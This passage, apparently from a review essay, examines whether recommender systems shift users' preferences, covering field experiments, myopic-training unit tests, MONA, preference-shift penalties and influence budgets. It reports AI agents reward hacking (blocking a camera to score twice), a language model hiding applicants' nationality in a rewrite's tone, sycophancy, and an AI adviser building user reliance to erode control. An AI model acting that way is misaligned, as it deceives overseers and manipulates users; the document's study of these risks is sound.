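The changes in the feed look small next to the change in behaviour, though. Games had the largest relative gain during the campaign, but only went from 3.9% to about 4.1% of recommendations. In total, less than half a percentage point of the average feed moved between categories. That shift alone seems too small to raise night-time use by 15%. Luo and colleagues think the recommender also got better at picking videos within each category, but they infer this from the higher viewing rates and don't observe it directly.

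Some users may also have got into the habit of staying up. Luo and colleagues argue that habit wouldn't explain why the mix of videos changed. That seems right, but habit and an adapting recommender could both have contributed. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that users became more attached to the platform.

The experiment shows why a lasting change in behaviour isn't enough to establish a change in taste. On a personalised platform, the change may last because the recommender has learned more about the user's existing tastes.

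### The sceptics' case

Sceptics of Russell's claim point first to how little direct evidence there is for it. Vendrov and Nixon had argued in a post for work on aligning recommenders with what users care about, but in 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". The large feed experiments have appeared since, but they measured political attitudes, and most of their results were null. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) describe the evidence for the first three ideas in their title as mixed, and complain that almost every paper seems to define them differently.

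Much of what people attribute to changed preferences also has simpler explanations. A commenter on Freitas-Groff's post pointed out that a recommender could produce the outcome Russell describes just by showing people the extreme political content they already click on, if that content happens to make them more extreme.

Users' behaviour can diverge even if their tastes never change. In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) studied the largest politics community on Reddit and found that moving a post from second place to first increased the number of comments it received by 43.6%. He estimated that if Reddit ranked posts to maximise each user's engagement, people who usually commented on articles from credible publishers would continue to do so, while those who usually commented on articles from less credible publishers would see and comment on more such articles. Moehring's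 model gives each user fixed preferences, so the growing gap comes entirely from what the ranking shows them, but an observer with only the comment records could mistake it for radicalisation.

Selection can mislead an observer in a similar way. In the Netflix model, about half of the difference in viewing between people who got a recommendation and those who didn't would have existed without the recommendation, so simply comparing the two groups would make the recommender's effect look about twice as large as it was.

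Freitas-Groff argues that a recommender would gain little by changing people's preferences. This argument is stronger if the change takes prolonged exposure, as it probably does with news channels, because the recommender would have collected clicks on many videos before anyone's preferences changed.

### What short experiments can miss

People who worry that recommenders change preferences can reply that these experiments are too short and affect too few people. Seven weeks or three months is a small part of the time that many people have spent on these platforms. The X experiment suggests that the starting point also matters. If the algorithm has its main effect when people first encounter it, turning it off for long-standing users won't reveal that effect, however large it was.

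Experiments on individual users also miss changes that affect everyone. Suppose recommenders have made the whole population keener on outrage, partly because journalists and politicians now produce more of it. People in both the treatment and control groups would have changed equally, so comparing the groups would show no difference. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats platforms as complex systems, in which effects on the whole can differ from what studying users one at a time would suggest.

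The treatment can even affect the control group. Luo and colleagues point out that their platform trains its recommender on data from all users, so what it learned from people who saw the sleep reminders could have changed everyone else's feed. They argue that their estimates are therefore lower bounds.

These are good reasons not to treat the null results as proof that recommenders leave people unchanged, but they aren't evidence that recommenders do change people. A large, slow effect and no effect would look the same in these experiments. We also can't estimate the effect over several years by multiplying up a seven-week effect, because the change may level off, as it did in Google's ad experiments after people's behaviour had changed for a while.

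### Side effect, reward or strategy?

The experiments mostly bear on the claim that recommenders change preferences as a side effect. Google's results support it if learning which ads to ignore counts as a change in preference. The X results support the related claim that recommenders change opinions. The Facebook and Instagram results are evidence against large effects that would wear off within three months of turning the algorithm off. The laboratory experiments show that displayed predictions affect the ratings people report, and the Netflix study concerns what people choose to watch, so neither is strong evidence about lasting changes in taste.

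Training rewards such changes only if the changed users engage more. Google's experiments are the most useful evidence here, because they showed that people click more on ads after seeing good ones. Google then built this effect into the objective it used to optimise its ads, so it rewarded its system for changing users by showing them better ads. On X, engagement rose while the algorithm was on, but the algorithm also picked more engaging posts, so we can't tell whether the shift in opinions contributed. The sleep-reminder campaign led to weeks of extra use, which would count as reward whether the users or the recommender had changed.

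None of this evidence shows that a deployed recommender has learned to change people to get more engagement. The commenter who offered the simpler explanation suggested testing for this by letting a recommender choose between an item people are likely to click and one they are less likely to click but that polarises those who do. Picking the second would suggest a strategy of changing people, but the commenter wasn't sure that a natural example of the second item exists.

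## Does a short planning horizon prevent preference shifting?

A short planning horizon removes one incentive for a recommender to shift its users' preferences, but it doesn't reliably prevent the shifts. The proposal is to train the recommender only on the response to the item it is showing now. Later clicks then add nothing to an item's reward, so training doesn't favour items for making a reader click more tomorrow. In the earlier example, a news app with a one-day horizon leads with the football report, because clicks on part two of the investigation don't count.

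Causal influence diagrams support the proposal. With a short planning horizon, today's article can still change a reader's interests, but tomorrow's clicks no longer count as a reward for today's decision, so the system has no instrumental control incentive over her interests.

This argument assumes that training ignores later rewards, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. It also covers only influence that is rewarded later.

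### Two tests of short-sightedness

Krueger and colleagues built two tiny environments to check whether supposedly short-sighted learners behave that way. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on individual pieces of code. In each one, a learner can do better later by doing worse now, and it fails if it does so. The environments are so simple that a learner is unlikely to pass just because it lacks the ability to find this strategy.

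In the prediction test, the learner predicts two numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers are random with mean zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, so a prediction of zero will have no error.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both gives an expected loss of 2 per step. Guessing just over 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to the loss but reduces the next step's loss by 1, so a learner that does this every time has an expected loss of about 1.25 per step. This is a simple version of Russell's worry that an algorithm might make its users more predictable.

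The other test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, which it can't see. It earns these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. With a discount factor of zero, the learner should defect every time. Cooperation, despite its name, counts as the failure here because the learner is giving up reward now for more reward later.

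Plain learners almost always passed both tests, but many failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. Failures were more common with more frequent copying and in larger populations, which are more likely to contain a few exceptional learners that do well by cooperating.

Learners failed even when the copying happened after every step, so the copying step's longer evaluation period can't fully explain the failures. A learner's latest reward already depends on its previous move, so selecting on that reward alone can favour cooperation. If one learner in a population of cooperators starts to defect, it earns 1/2, and training copies it. At the next step, it faces its own defection and earns −1/2, while the cooperators still earn 0.

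### How Q-learning came to cooperate

Q-learning can fail the prisoner's dilemma test without any copying. With a discount factor of zero, it estimates only the average immediate reward of each move and usually makes the move with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues had it explore at random 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

If both previous moves were equally likely, the estimates would be the column averages in the table: 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so the learner would defect. But the learner tends to repeat its previous move. When it cooperates, it has usually just cooperated, so it usually gets 0. If a few lucky defections raise the estimate for defecting, the learner starts to defect repeatedly and gets −1/2 each time after the first. This lowers the estimate again, and the learner returns to cooperating.

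In the failed runs, both estimates hovered around −0.07, which fits this explanation. Cooperating averages −0.07 if 7% of cooperative moves follow a defection, and defecting averages −0.07 if 43% of defections follow a cooperative move. Over a long run, the learner switches from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back, so at these rates it cooperates about 86% of the time.

The result is more fragile than three runs out of five suggests, since Q-learning failed in only 10 of a larger set of 30 runs that included those five. Those failures also required a special start, in which Krueger and colleagues set the previous move to "cooperate" and gave the learner a made-up record of defecting and losing half a point. Without this start, it always learned to defect. Once cooperation was established, though, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

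The failure depends on the learner not seeing its previous move. If it could, it would compare the two moves within each row of the table, and defecting gives the higher reward in both rows. A recommender can't see its users' interests, so it could make a similar mistake. An app that shows a reader politics every day estimates her click rate on politics from days when she has already read a lot of it, so it attributes the effect of earlier articles to today's. We can't tell from the unit test how large this error would be with real readers.

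### Moving learners between copies

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. They ran several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moved every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner that arrives. Population-based training compares learners with each other, so it is less likely to copy a learner that raises another's reward at the expense of its own. Context swapping should work best when there are more copies than steps between comparisons, because then no learner can return to a copy it improved until after the next comparison.

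In both unit tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was a population of 10 with copying after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented the Q-learning failure in every run.

Moving recommenders between copies of the environment did not work in the news simulation. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the users drifted. Without population-based training, it mainly made the recommenders learn less well. Krueger and colleagues think this is because each copy of the news simulation develops its own audience, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the same move is best in every copy. A recommender that has adapted to one audience then moves to another, where different recommendations may work best.

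A company could try something similar by rotating groups of users among the versions of its recommender in an A/B test. That would make it harder for a version to win by creating habits in its users. But it would also be harder to notice that a version was slowly driving people away, because the other versions would share the loss of users.

### Short-sighted training on long-run measures

A company can also lengthen the horizon by accident through its choice of what to predict. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of YouTube, which in 2016 chose videos by how much watch time it expected them to add over a whole session. Such a system picks the video with the highest prediction without planning ahead, but the watch time that follows a video depends on what the system recommends next. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly deploying and retraining such a system amounts to long-horizon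 reinforcement learning, and that it reaches the same optimum if the predictions are accurate enough.

Suppose the news app predicts total clicks over two days, and its current version always shows football on the second day. Leading with the investigation then brings 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 clicks, while leading with football brings 1.0. If the log includes some readers who saw part two, the next version learns that people who have seen part one click on part two 80% of the time, so it starts showing them part two. Leading with the investigation now brings 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 clicks, so the version after that leads with the investigation. Retraining has arrived at the best two-day plan even though none of the versions planned ahead.

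In practice, long-run predictions are hard to get right, users change for other reasons, and platforms filter and reorder the results. Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet studied how much these complications limit the effect. They suggest treating the longest period covered by a system's metrics as its real horizon.

### Three effects of a longer horizon

Suppose a company does manage to keep the horizon short. Researchers have disagreed about whether that helps. Some recommend short horizons to avoid influence on users, while others point out that some kinds of influence pay off immediately and that a longer horizon can remove them. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by distinguishing three effects of lengthening the horizon:

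- *More kinds of influence become possible.* If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, a system that is trained over only five can't complete the change during training.
- *Slow influence starts to pay.* A system can convert Bob to conspiracy theories in one step, but doing so earns more than leaving him alone only if the horizon is at least three steps.
- *Delayed costs start to count.* Some influence gains clicks now and loses more of them later, so it is worthwhile only for a system that ignores the later losses.

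A short horizon therefore protects users better against slow manipulation, while a long one protects them better against tricks that backfire.

A short planning horizon does not fully prevent slow manipulation. A recommender that maximises the next click can still shift a user's preferences over ten steps if every step happens to get clicks. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) make the same point about short-sighted systems in general, although they consider a system that stumbles on a harmful strategy much less dangerous than one that searches for it. Users' preferences also drifted under short-sighted recommenders in a 2022 simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues.

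A one-step horizon doesn't help once a user's tastes have changed, either. In the example of Bob, a system with this horizon leaves him alone while he is normal. But if a friend converts him, the system will show him conspiracy theories at every step, because he now scores them at +100. Bob would have gone back to normal if the system had left him alone, so its recommendations keep him converted even though it doesn't plan ahead.

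What counts as one step also matters. Suppose an app picks 20 posts at once and its reward is the total number of clicks on them. The first few posts can put the reader in a mood to click on the rest, and the system is rewarded for this influence within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that the system can't do unacceptable harm in any one. For a recommender, this would mean rewarding each post separately.

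### Clickbait

Carroll and colleagues illustrate delayed costs with clickbait that leaves users disillusioned. Here is a version of their example with made-up click rates:

| Reader's state | Honest headline | Misleading headline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Disillusioned | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose a misleading headline leaves the reader disillusioned at the next step, and an honest one restores her trust. A system with a one-step horizon shows the trusting reader clickbait, because she clicks on it with probability 0.7, compared with 0.5 for an honest headline. It then shows the disillusioned reader an honest headline, because her click probability is 0.2 for that and 0.1 for clickbait. Once she trusts it again, it goes back to clickbait. This cycle leaves her disillusioned half the time and averages 0.45 clicks per step, while showing only honest headlines would average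 0.5.

Planning two steps ahead is enough to fix this. Starting with clickbait brings at most 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 clicks over two steps, while an honest headline followed by clickbait brings 1.2. If the system makes a new two-step plan at every step, it puts off the clickbait each time and never shows it. If its plans account for the reader leaving after ten steps, it shows clickbait only at the tenth, when there are no later clicks to lose.

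However, a longer horizon may replace one problem with another. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that stops promoting clickbait when its horizon gets longer but then learns to addict users. They say it is still unclear whether real recommenders trained with reinforcement learning find such harmful long-term strategies.

The best horizon is also hard to find by trial and error, because lengthening the horizon doesn't always change the effects in the same direction. Carroll and colleagues constructed an example in which the optimal policy influences the user at every odd horizon and leaves the user alone at every even one. They expect such cases to be very rare in practice.

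### Adding foresight through approval

A one-step horizon also rules out plans that users would welcome. The short-sighted news app never leads with the investigation, even if readers would be glad to have followed it. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is an attempt to get some of this foresight back. The system still maximises only its immediate reward, but the reward now has two parts,

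$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the ordinary immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later on. At a news app, an editor could give part one a high score because it prepares readers for part two.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on small artificial tasks. In one, an agent on a grid is supposed to push a single box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original experiment's released data that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated this way 91.5% of the time, while those trained with MONA never did.

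The overseer has to score an action without seeing its results. In another task, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each rewrite by how well a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision from it. The cheating returned despite the one-step horizon, as the model learned to hint at nationality through the rewrite's tone. An editor who scored articles by their measured effect on next month's engagement would similarly recreate the incentive to change readers.

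MONA doesn't prevent tricks that work in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, and clickbait is similar. They don't recommend the method for current systems, because they think today's risks are too limited to justify the likely loss in performance.

Good approval scores may also be hard to produce. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera task with one that learned from examples. In the best version, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath also trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath thinks a short horizon suits recommenders in principle, and that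 the main difficulty is building an approval score that measures value to the user and not just engagement.

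## How well do penalties on preference shifts work?

Carroll and colleagues introduced penalties on preference shifts in the same 2022 simulation in which they found that even short-sighted recommenders caused drift. The penalties kept users close to their original tastes but reduced engagement by about 30%. There seems to be no published test of such a penalty on real users.

A penalty lets the recommender plan ahead but lowers its reward if the plan changes what users want. To apply one, a company has to forecast how a recommender would change its users and decide which changes to leave unpenalised.

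### Forecasting preferences from logs

Carroll and colleagues start from logs of the lists that a platform showed each user and the items she chose. They train a neural network to estimate a user's preferences at the next step from her history. They assume a rule for how preferences determine choices, and use it to predict what she will pick from the next list. Training adjusts the network to make these predictions fit the logged choices. The logs don't record preferences, so the network learns whichever preferences best explain the choices under the assumed rule.

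The company can then simulate a recommender that it hasn't launched:

1. The network estimates a user's current preferences from her real history.
2. The new recommender produces a list.
3. The simulation draws a choice from the predicted probabilities.
4. The list and the choice join her history, and the cycle repeats.

Averaging over many runs gives a forecast of her preferences.

This forecast starts from today's users, whom the old recommender has already influenced. If that recommender has pushed them to an extreme, a new one that keeps them there will appear to change nothing. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and a third to simulate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. Penalised training relies on these estimates, which were generally somewhat less accurate than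 the forecasts.

### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues list a few preference shifts that they are willing to trust, which they call *safe shifts*. They treat large departures from these as potentially unwanted, without trying to define harmful shifts.

The simplest baseline is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as a deviation. They call this very crude because people's tastes change anyway. Their second baseline is meant to capture how the user's preferences would change naturally. Ideally, it would describe a user who could see and take in all the available content, and so had full control over how her preferences developed. No such user exists, so they use the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random.

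### The penalty in symbols

Let $x_t^\pi$ be the item that the user chooses at step $t$ when recommender $\pi$ makes the lists, and let $u_t^\pi$ be her preferences at that point. Both are vectors, and the item's value to her is their product, $(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^\pi$. If $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what her preferences would have been under a safe shift, the deviation is

$$D(u^\pi, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^\pi - (x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

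The deviation from a baseline is the total value a user placed on the items she chose, at the time she chose them, minus the value she would have placed on the same items with the baseline preferences. If she valued a political story at 0.9 when she chose it and would have valued it at 0.2 with her initial preferences, that story adds 0.7 to the deviation from her initial preferences.

The training objective subtracts both deviations from engagement:

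$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^\pi\right] - \nu_1 D(u^\pi, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^\pi, u^{\text{rnd}}),$$

where $u_0$ stands for her initial preferences, $u^{\text{rnd}}$ for those she would have with random recommendations, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the size of the penalties. (The paper's pseudocode adds the deviation instead of subtracting it, presumably by mistake.) Collecting terms and rescaling gives

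$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^\pi + \nu_1' (x_t^\pi)^\top u_0 + \nu_2' (x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right].$$

The penalised recommender earns reward for items that suit the user's current preferences, their original preferences and the preferences they would have after seeing random lists. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three equally, which corresponds to $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$. If $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ were both 1/2, the objective would no longer include the user's current preferences.

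### A test in which manipulation pays

In the simulated world, each type of content and each user's preference is a direction on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points the same way as her preference, 0 if it is at a right angle and −1 if it points the opposite way. "Engagement" in this test means the total value of the items users choose, measured by their preferences at the time, not the number of clicks. Users choose an item from every list and can't leave.

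All the simulated users start with preferences near 130°. They choose most consistently when their preferences are near 80° or 270°, and the effect is four times as strong at 270°. A recommender can get more engagement from consistent users, so it gains by moving them towards 270°. It can do this because users change their preferences to suit what they expect to see. They assume that future lists will resemble the most common items in the current one, and tend to adopt preferences that such lists would satisfy. This rule is adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

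The recommender picks from six possible lists, each a spread of content centred on a different direction. Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 logged histories of ten steps each, trained the forecasting network on 7,500 of them, and checked its predictions on the rest. They also gave the method the users' true choice rule.

They compared reinforcement learning with a myopic system, each with and without the penalty. In the main comparison they trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users and used the true rules of preference change to calculate the scores, so errors in the learned forecasts played no part. Each score is an average over 1,000 runs:

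| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random lists | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

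Without the penalty, reinforcement learning moved users' preferences far from where they started and gathered them in one region of the circle. The items users then chose suited their new preferences well but had almost no value under their original ones. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to both baselines.

### What the penalty cost

Under reinforcement learning, the penalty cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, though Carroll and colleagues call the drop slight. The penalised system ended up with less engagement than the unpenalised myopic recommender, which doesn't plan ahead.

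The penalty seems to work better on the myopic system, where it raised both engagement (from 5.71 to 6.20) and the combined score, but I wouldn't give this much weight. Carroll and colleagues say the penalised myopic systems behave somewhat arbitrarily because they pursue the penalised objective one step at a time. The results also come from a single environment with one set of penalty weights, so they don't show whether a smaller penalty would have prevented most of the shift with less loss of engagement.

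The combined score is a weak measure of success because it is the penalised objective itself, with the same equal weights. The penalised systems were trained to maximise it and the others were not, so a higher score mainly shows that the training worked. Carroll and colleagues argue that the sum is a better proxy for what users really value than any of its parts, but a more independent test would use a measure of users' welfare that was not part of the objective.

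Although $D$ is supposed to measure distance, it can be negative. For the penalised reinforcement learning system, the deviation from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, meaning that the items users chose suited their old tastes better than their current ones. Since the objective subtracts $D$, a negative deviation increases the objective. The penalty therefore both discourages the recommender from changing people's preferences and rewards it for showing them what they used to like.

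### Errors in the forecast

A real company wouldn't know how its users' preferences change, so it would have to train and evaluate the recommender with the learned network. Carroll and colleagues tested both steps for reinforcement learning. Here "true" scores use the simulated users' actual rules and "estimated" scores use the network:

| Trained on | Penalty | True engagement | Estimated engagement | True combined score | Estimated combined score |
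| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated users | No | 7.49 | 5.58 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Simulated users | Yes | 5.28 | 5.42 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned network | No | 6.40 | 6.49 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Learned network | Yes | 5.48 | 5.78 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Training on the network worked almost as well as training on the users themselves. The penalised system had a true combined score of 15.52 when trained on the network and 16.05 when trained directly on users.

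Evaluation was less accurate. The network's estimates correctly ranked both penalised systems above both unpenalised ones, but put the two penalised systems in the wrong order. The estimated scores were also much too high for the systems that shifted preferences most. The unpenalised system trained on users had an estimated combined score of 8.91, but its true score was 6.33. Partly because of this, the estimated gap between that system and its penalised counterpart was 5.96, compared with a true gap of 9.72. The estimated score for the unpenalised system trained on the network was more than double the true one.

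A likely reason is that these systems led users into situations that were rare in the logs. If so, the forecasts are least reliable for the recommenders that most need checking. A company that only compared two systems might still correctly identify the safer one, but a company that approved any system above a fixed score could approve a manipulative system.

The network also underestimated how much the penalty reduced engagement for the systems trained on users, putting the reduction at 3% when it was actually 30%.

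### When the choice rule is wrong

Suppose a reader who sees equal amounts of politics and football goes from picking politics 80% of the time to 90%. An app that assumes her consistency, $\beta$, is fixed at 1 will estimate that her preference for politics has grown by more than half, from $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. If she has only become more consistent, the penalty applies to a preference shift that didn't happen.

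Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when the assumed pattern of consistency is wrong. With a moderate error, the network's estimates of preferences were still about as good as estimates made with full knowledge of how preferences change. Larger errors made them worse. But they didn't train a penalised recommender with the wrong choice rule, so we don't know how much protection the penalty would have given.

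A wrong rule also tended to make the network worse at predicting choices. A company can observe choices, so it could compare several rules to see which one gives the best predictions. But this check can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same choices, as with the reader who picks politics more often.

### Random lists as a stand-in for no recommender

A random feed is quite different from having no recommender. Without a recommender, a reader might subscribe to a newspaper, search for a subject or ask a friend. With a random feed, she has to pick from whatever it shows her, which might broaden her tastes or put her off reading altogether.

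The result also depends on the platform's mix of content. If two thirds of the videos on a site are about gaming, a random feed will mostly show gaming, and any taste for gaming that users acquire from it will count as natural. The simulation avoided this problem by spreading content evenly around the circle. Even so, random lists moved most users from around 130° towards 80°, so the "natural" shift was itself large.

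The simulated logs made this baseline unusually easy to estimate. Half of them came from a recommender that showed the same even mix as the random baseline 80% of the time. Carroll and colleagues did this to represent a platform whose earlier recommenders were similar to the baseline but not identical. A platform that has spent ten years personalising its feed would have few such logs. It would have to either collect them by giving some users a worse service or rely on the network to extrapolate.

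### Welcome changes

The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose a music app introduces someone to jazz. She valued it at 0.2 when she joined and values it at 0.9 now, but with random recommendations she would value it at only 0.3. With equal weights on her current, initial and counterfactual preferences, a jazz track scores 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4. A pop track that she would value at 0.6 in all three cases scores 1.8, so the penalised app plays pop even though she now prefers jazz. The same arithmetic would steer an app away from recommending conspiracy theories to a user it had drawn into them, which looks like a much better result.

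If a friend had introduced her to jazz, the random baseline could have helped. She would have come to like jazz even with random recommendations, so a jazz track would score 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.0 and beat pop. But the network would have to infer from her listening history that the app hadn't caused the change.

The objective can also give the recommender an incentive to keep users' preferences from changing. The recommender scores highest when one item suits all three versions of the user, which is easier if her current preferences stay near the baselines. Krueger and colleagues warned about this kind of incentive. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem for a system based only on initial preferences, and combine several measures partly to hedge against it. They also accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

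### How large does the penalty have to be?

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, worked out how large a penalty must be, relative to the reward for engagement, to guarantee stable opinions in a mathematical model. In the model, people's opinions on several topics depend on their friends, their inner beliefs and the recommender. The baseline is the set of opinions people would settle on without recommendations. Mariano and Frasca can calculate it exactly because they assume the recommender observes everyone's opinions and knows the whole social network.

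For one user and one topic, let $x$ be her opinion, with zero as the neutral point, and let $u$ be the slant of the recommendation. The recommender minimises the total over time of

$$-w_E\,xu + w_P\,x^2 + w_D\,(x - x_{\text{eq}})^2 + w_X\,u^2.$$

The first term rewards recommendations that agree with her, as a proxy for engagement. The others penalise extreme opinions, deviation from the baseline $x_{\text{eq}}$, and strong recommendations. A stable solution is guaranteed if

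$$w_D + w_P > \frac{w_E^2}{4 w_X}.$$

The condition comes from comparing the recommender's reward from engagement with the penalties on her opinion when that opinion is fixed at $x$. The reward, minus the penalty for the strength of the recommendation, is at most $w_E^2 x^2 / 4w_X$. The two penalties on her opinion grow roughly as $(w_D + w_P)x^2$. If the net reward from engagement grows faster than these penalties, the recommender gains more as her opinion becomes more extreme. Because the engagement weight is squared, doubling it requires penalties four times as large to offset it.

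When the condition fails, opinions can grow without limit, or there may be no best recommendation. Neither outcome is inevitable, since friends and inner beliefs also pull people's opinions back. Unlimited opinions are an artefact of the model, but the equivalent on a real platform might be pushing people to one end of the scale. The formula doesn't apply directly to Carroll and colleagues' penalty, which uses a different measure of engagement, but it shows that a penalty isn't enough if the reward for engagement is too large.

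A follow-up, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), adds a penalty for recommendations far from a user's current opinion and classifies the ways badly chosen weights can fail. Another, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), covers how to build the recommender once the weights are suitable. The best recommender may need to know the opinions of everyone in the network to make each recommendation, so Mariano and Frasca also design versions that use only part of this information, which usually perform somewhat worse.

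### Budgets instead of penalties

With a penalty, a large enough gain in engagement can still pay for a large shift. A budget rules this out by setting a limit that no amount of engagement can buy off. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose two such limits. They measure the system's influence at step $t$ as the distance between the preferences a person is expected to have under the system's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

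$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right).$$

The sum of these distances over time must stay within a budget $B$, and each one must stay below a cap $\delta_{\max}$.

Under these formulas, a lasting shift uses up the budget at every step, even after the person has stopped changing. If a recommender moves someone by 0.1 and she stays there for 50 steps, the total is 5, the same as for a shift of 1 that lasts five steps. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how quickly preferences change, but as written it limits how far they can be from the baseline at any time, so someone could move the full permitted distance in one step.

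Comparing expected preferences can also hide influence. If a recommender pushed a user to the left or to the right with equal probability, her expected position might not move, and the measured influence would then be zero. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would avoid this.

Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch and report no experiment. They leave open the size of the budget and the choice of baseline, and suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor. They also point out that a baseline of no intervention works badly when people are already on a harmful course, as with addiction.

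### Users who limit their own drift

Users could also set the limit themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user who clicks less often after noticing that her opinion has moved too far. Her next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her friends' opinions and, if she clicks, the recommendation.

Suppose she has no friends in the model, and the weights are 0.4 on her original opinion, 0.2 on her current one and 0.4 on the recommendation. If the platform keeps recommending the same view and she always clicks, she ends up halfway between her original opinion and that view. If she clicks half the time, she moves about 27% of the way toward that view.

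The reactive user divides her click probability by a fixed factor each time her opinion is more than a set distance from where it began. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would take her beyond that distance, her click probability eventually falls to zero. Her opinion then returns to its starting point if there is no social influence, but if there is, the platform can still affect her through friends who keep clicking.

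This rule prevents drift because the user effectively stops using the recommender, and her click probability can never rise again. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh find that she is better off only if she values keeping her original opinion more than what she gets from the content. She also has to notice the drift, which may be hard if her views have changed gradually and she agrees with the new ones.

### Limits that move with the user

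Any limit on influence needs a reference point that the system can't move. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows what can go wrong without one, using a model of an AI adviser. The adviser can act only through a person who follows its advice some fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the time. Certain messages make her more reliant, so that

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

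where $\eta(m_t)$ is how much message $m_t$ builds reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades.

A regulator might check before launch that $\varepsilon_0$ is low, and require that no message change the person's behaviour by more than $\varepsilon_t$. Every message would pass, because a person who follows advice 10% of the time ($\varepsilon_t = 0.1$) can't change her behaviour by more than 10% in response to any one message, but $\varepsilon_t$ could still keep rising. Oberman proves that a certificate that uses only $\varepsilon_0$ and ignores how long the adviser will operate can't guarantee a useful limit on the eventual loss of control.

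Whether the adviser gains by building reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. In one example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises reliance by up to 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in each later round, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per round. Starting from no reliance, the later gains total about 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session, so the best strategy builds reliance only in the longer session.

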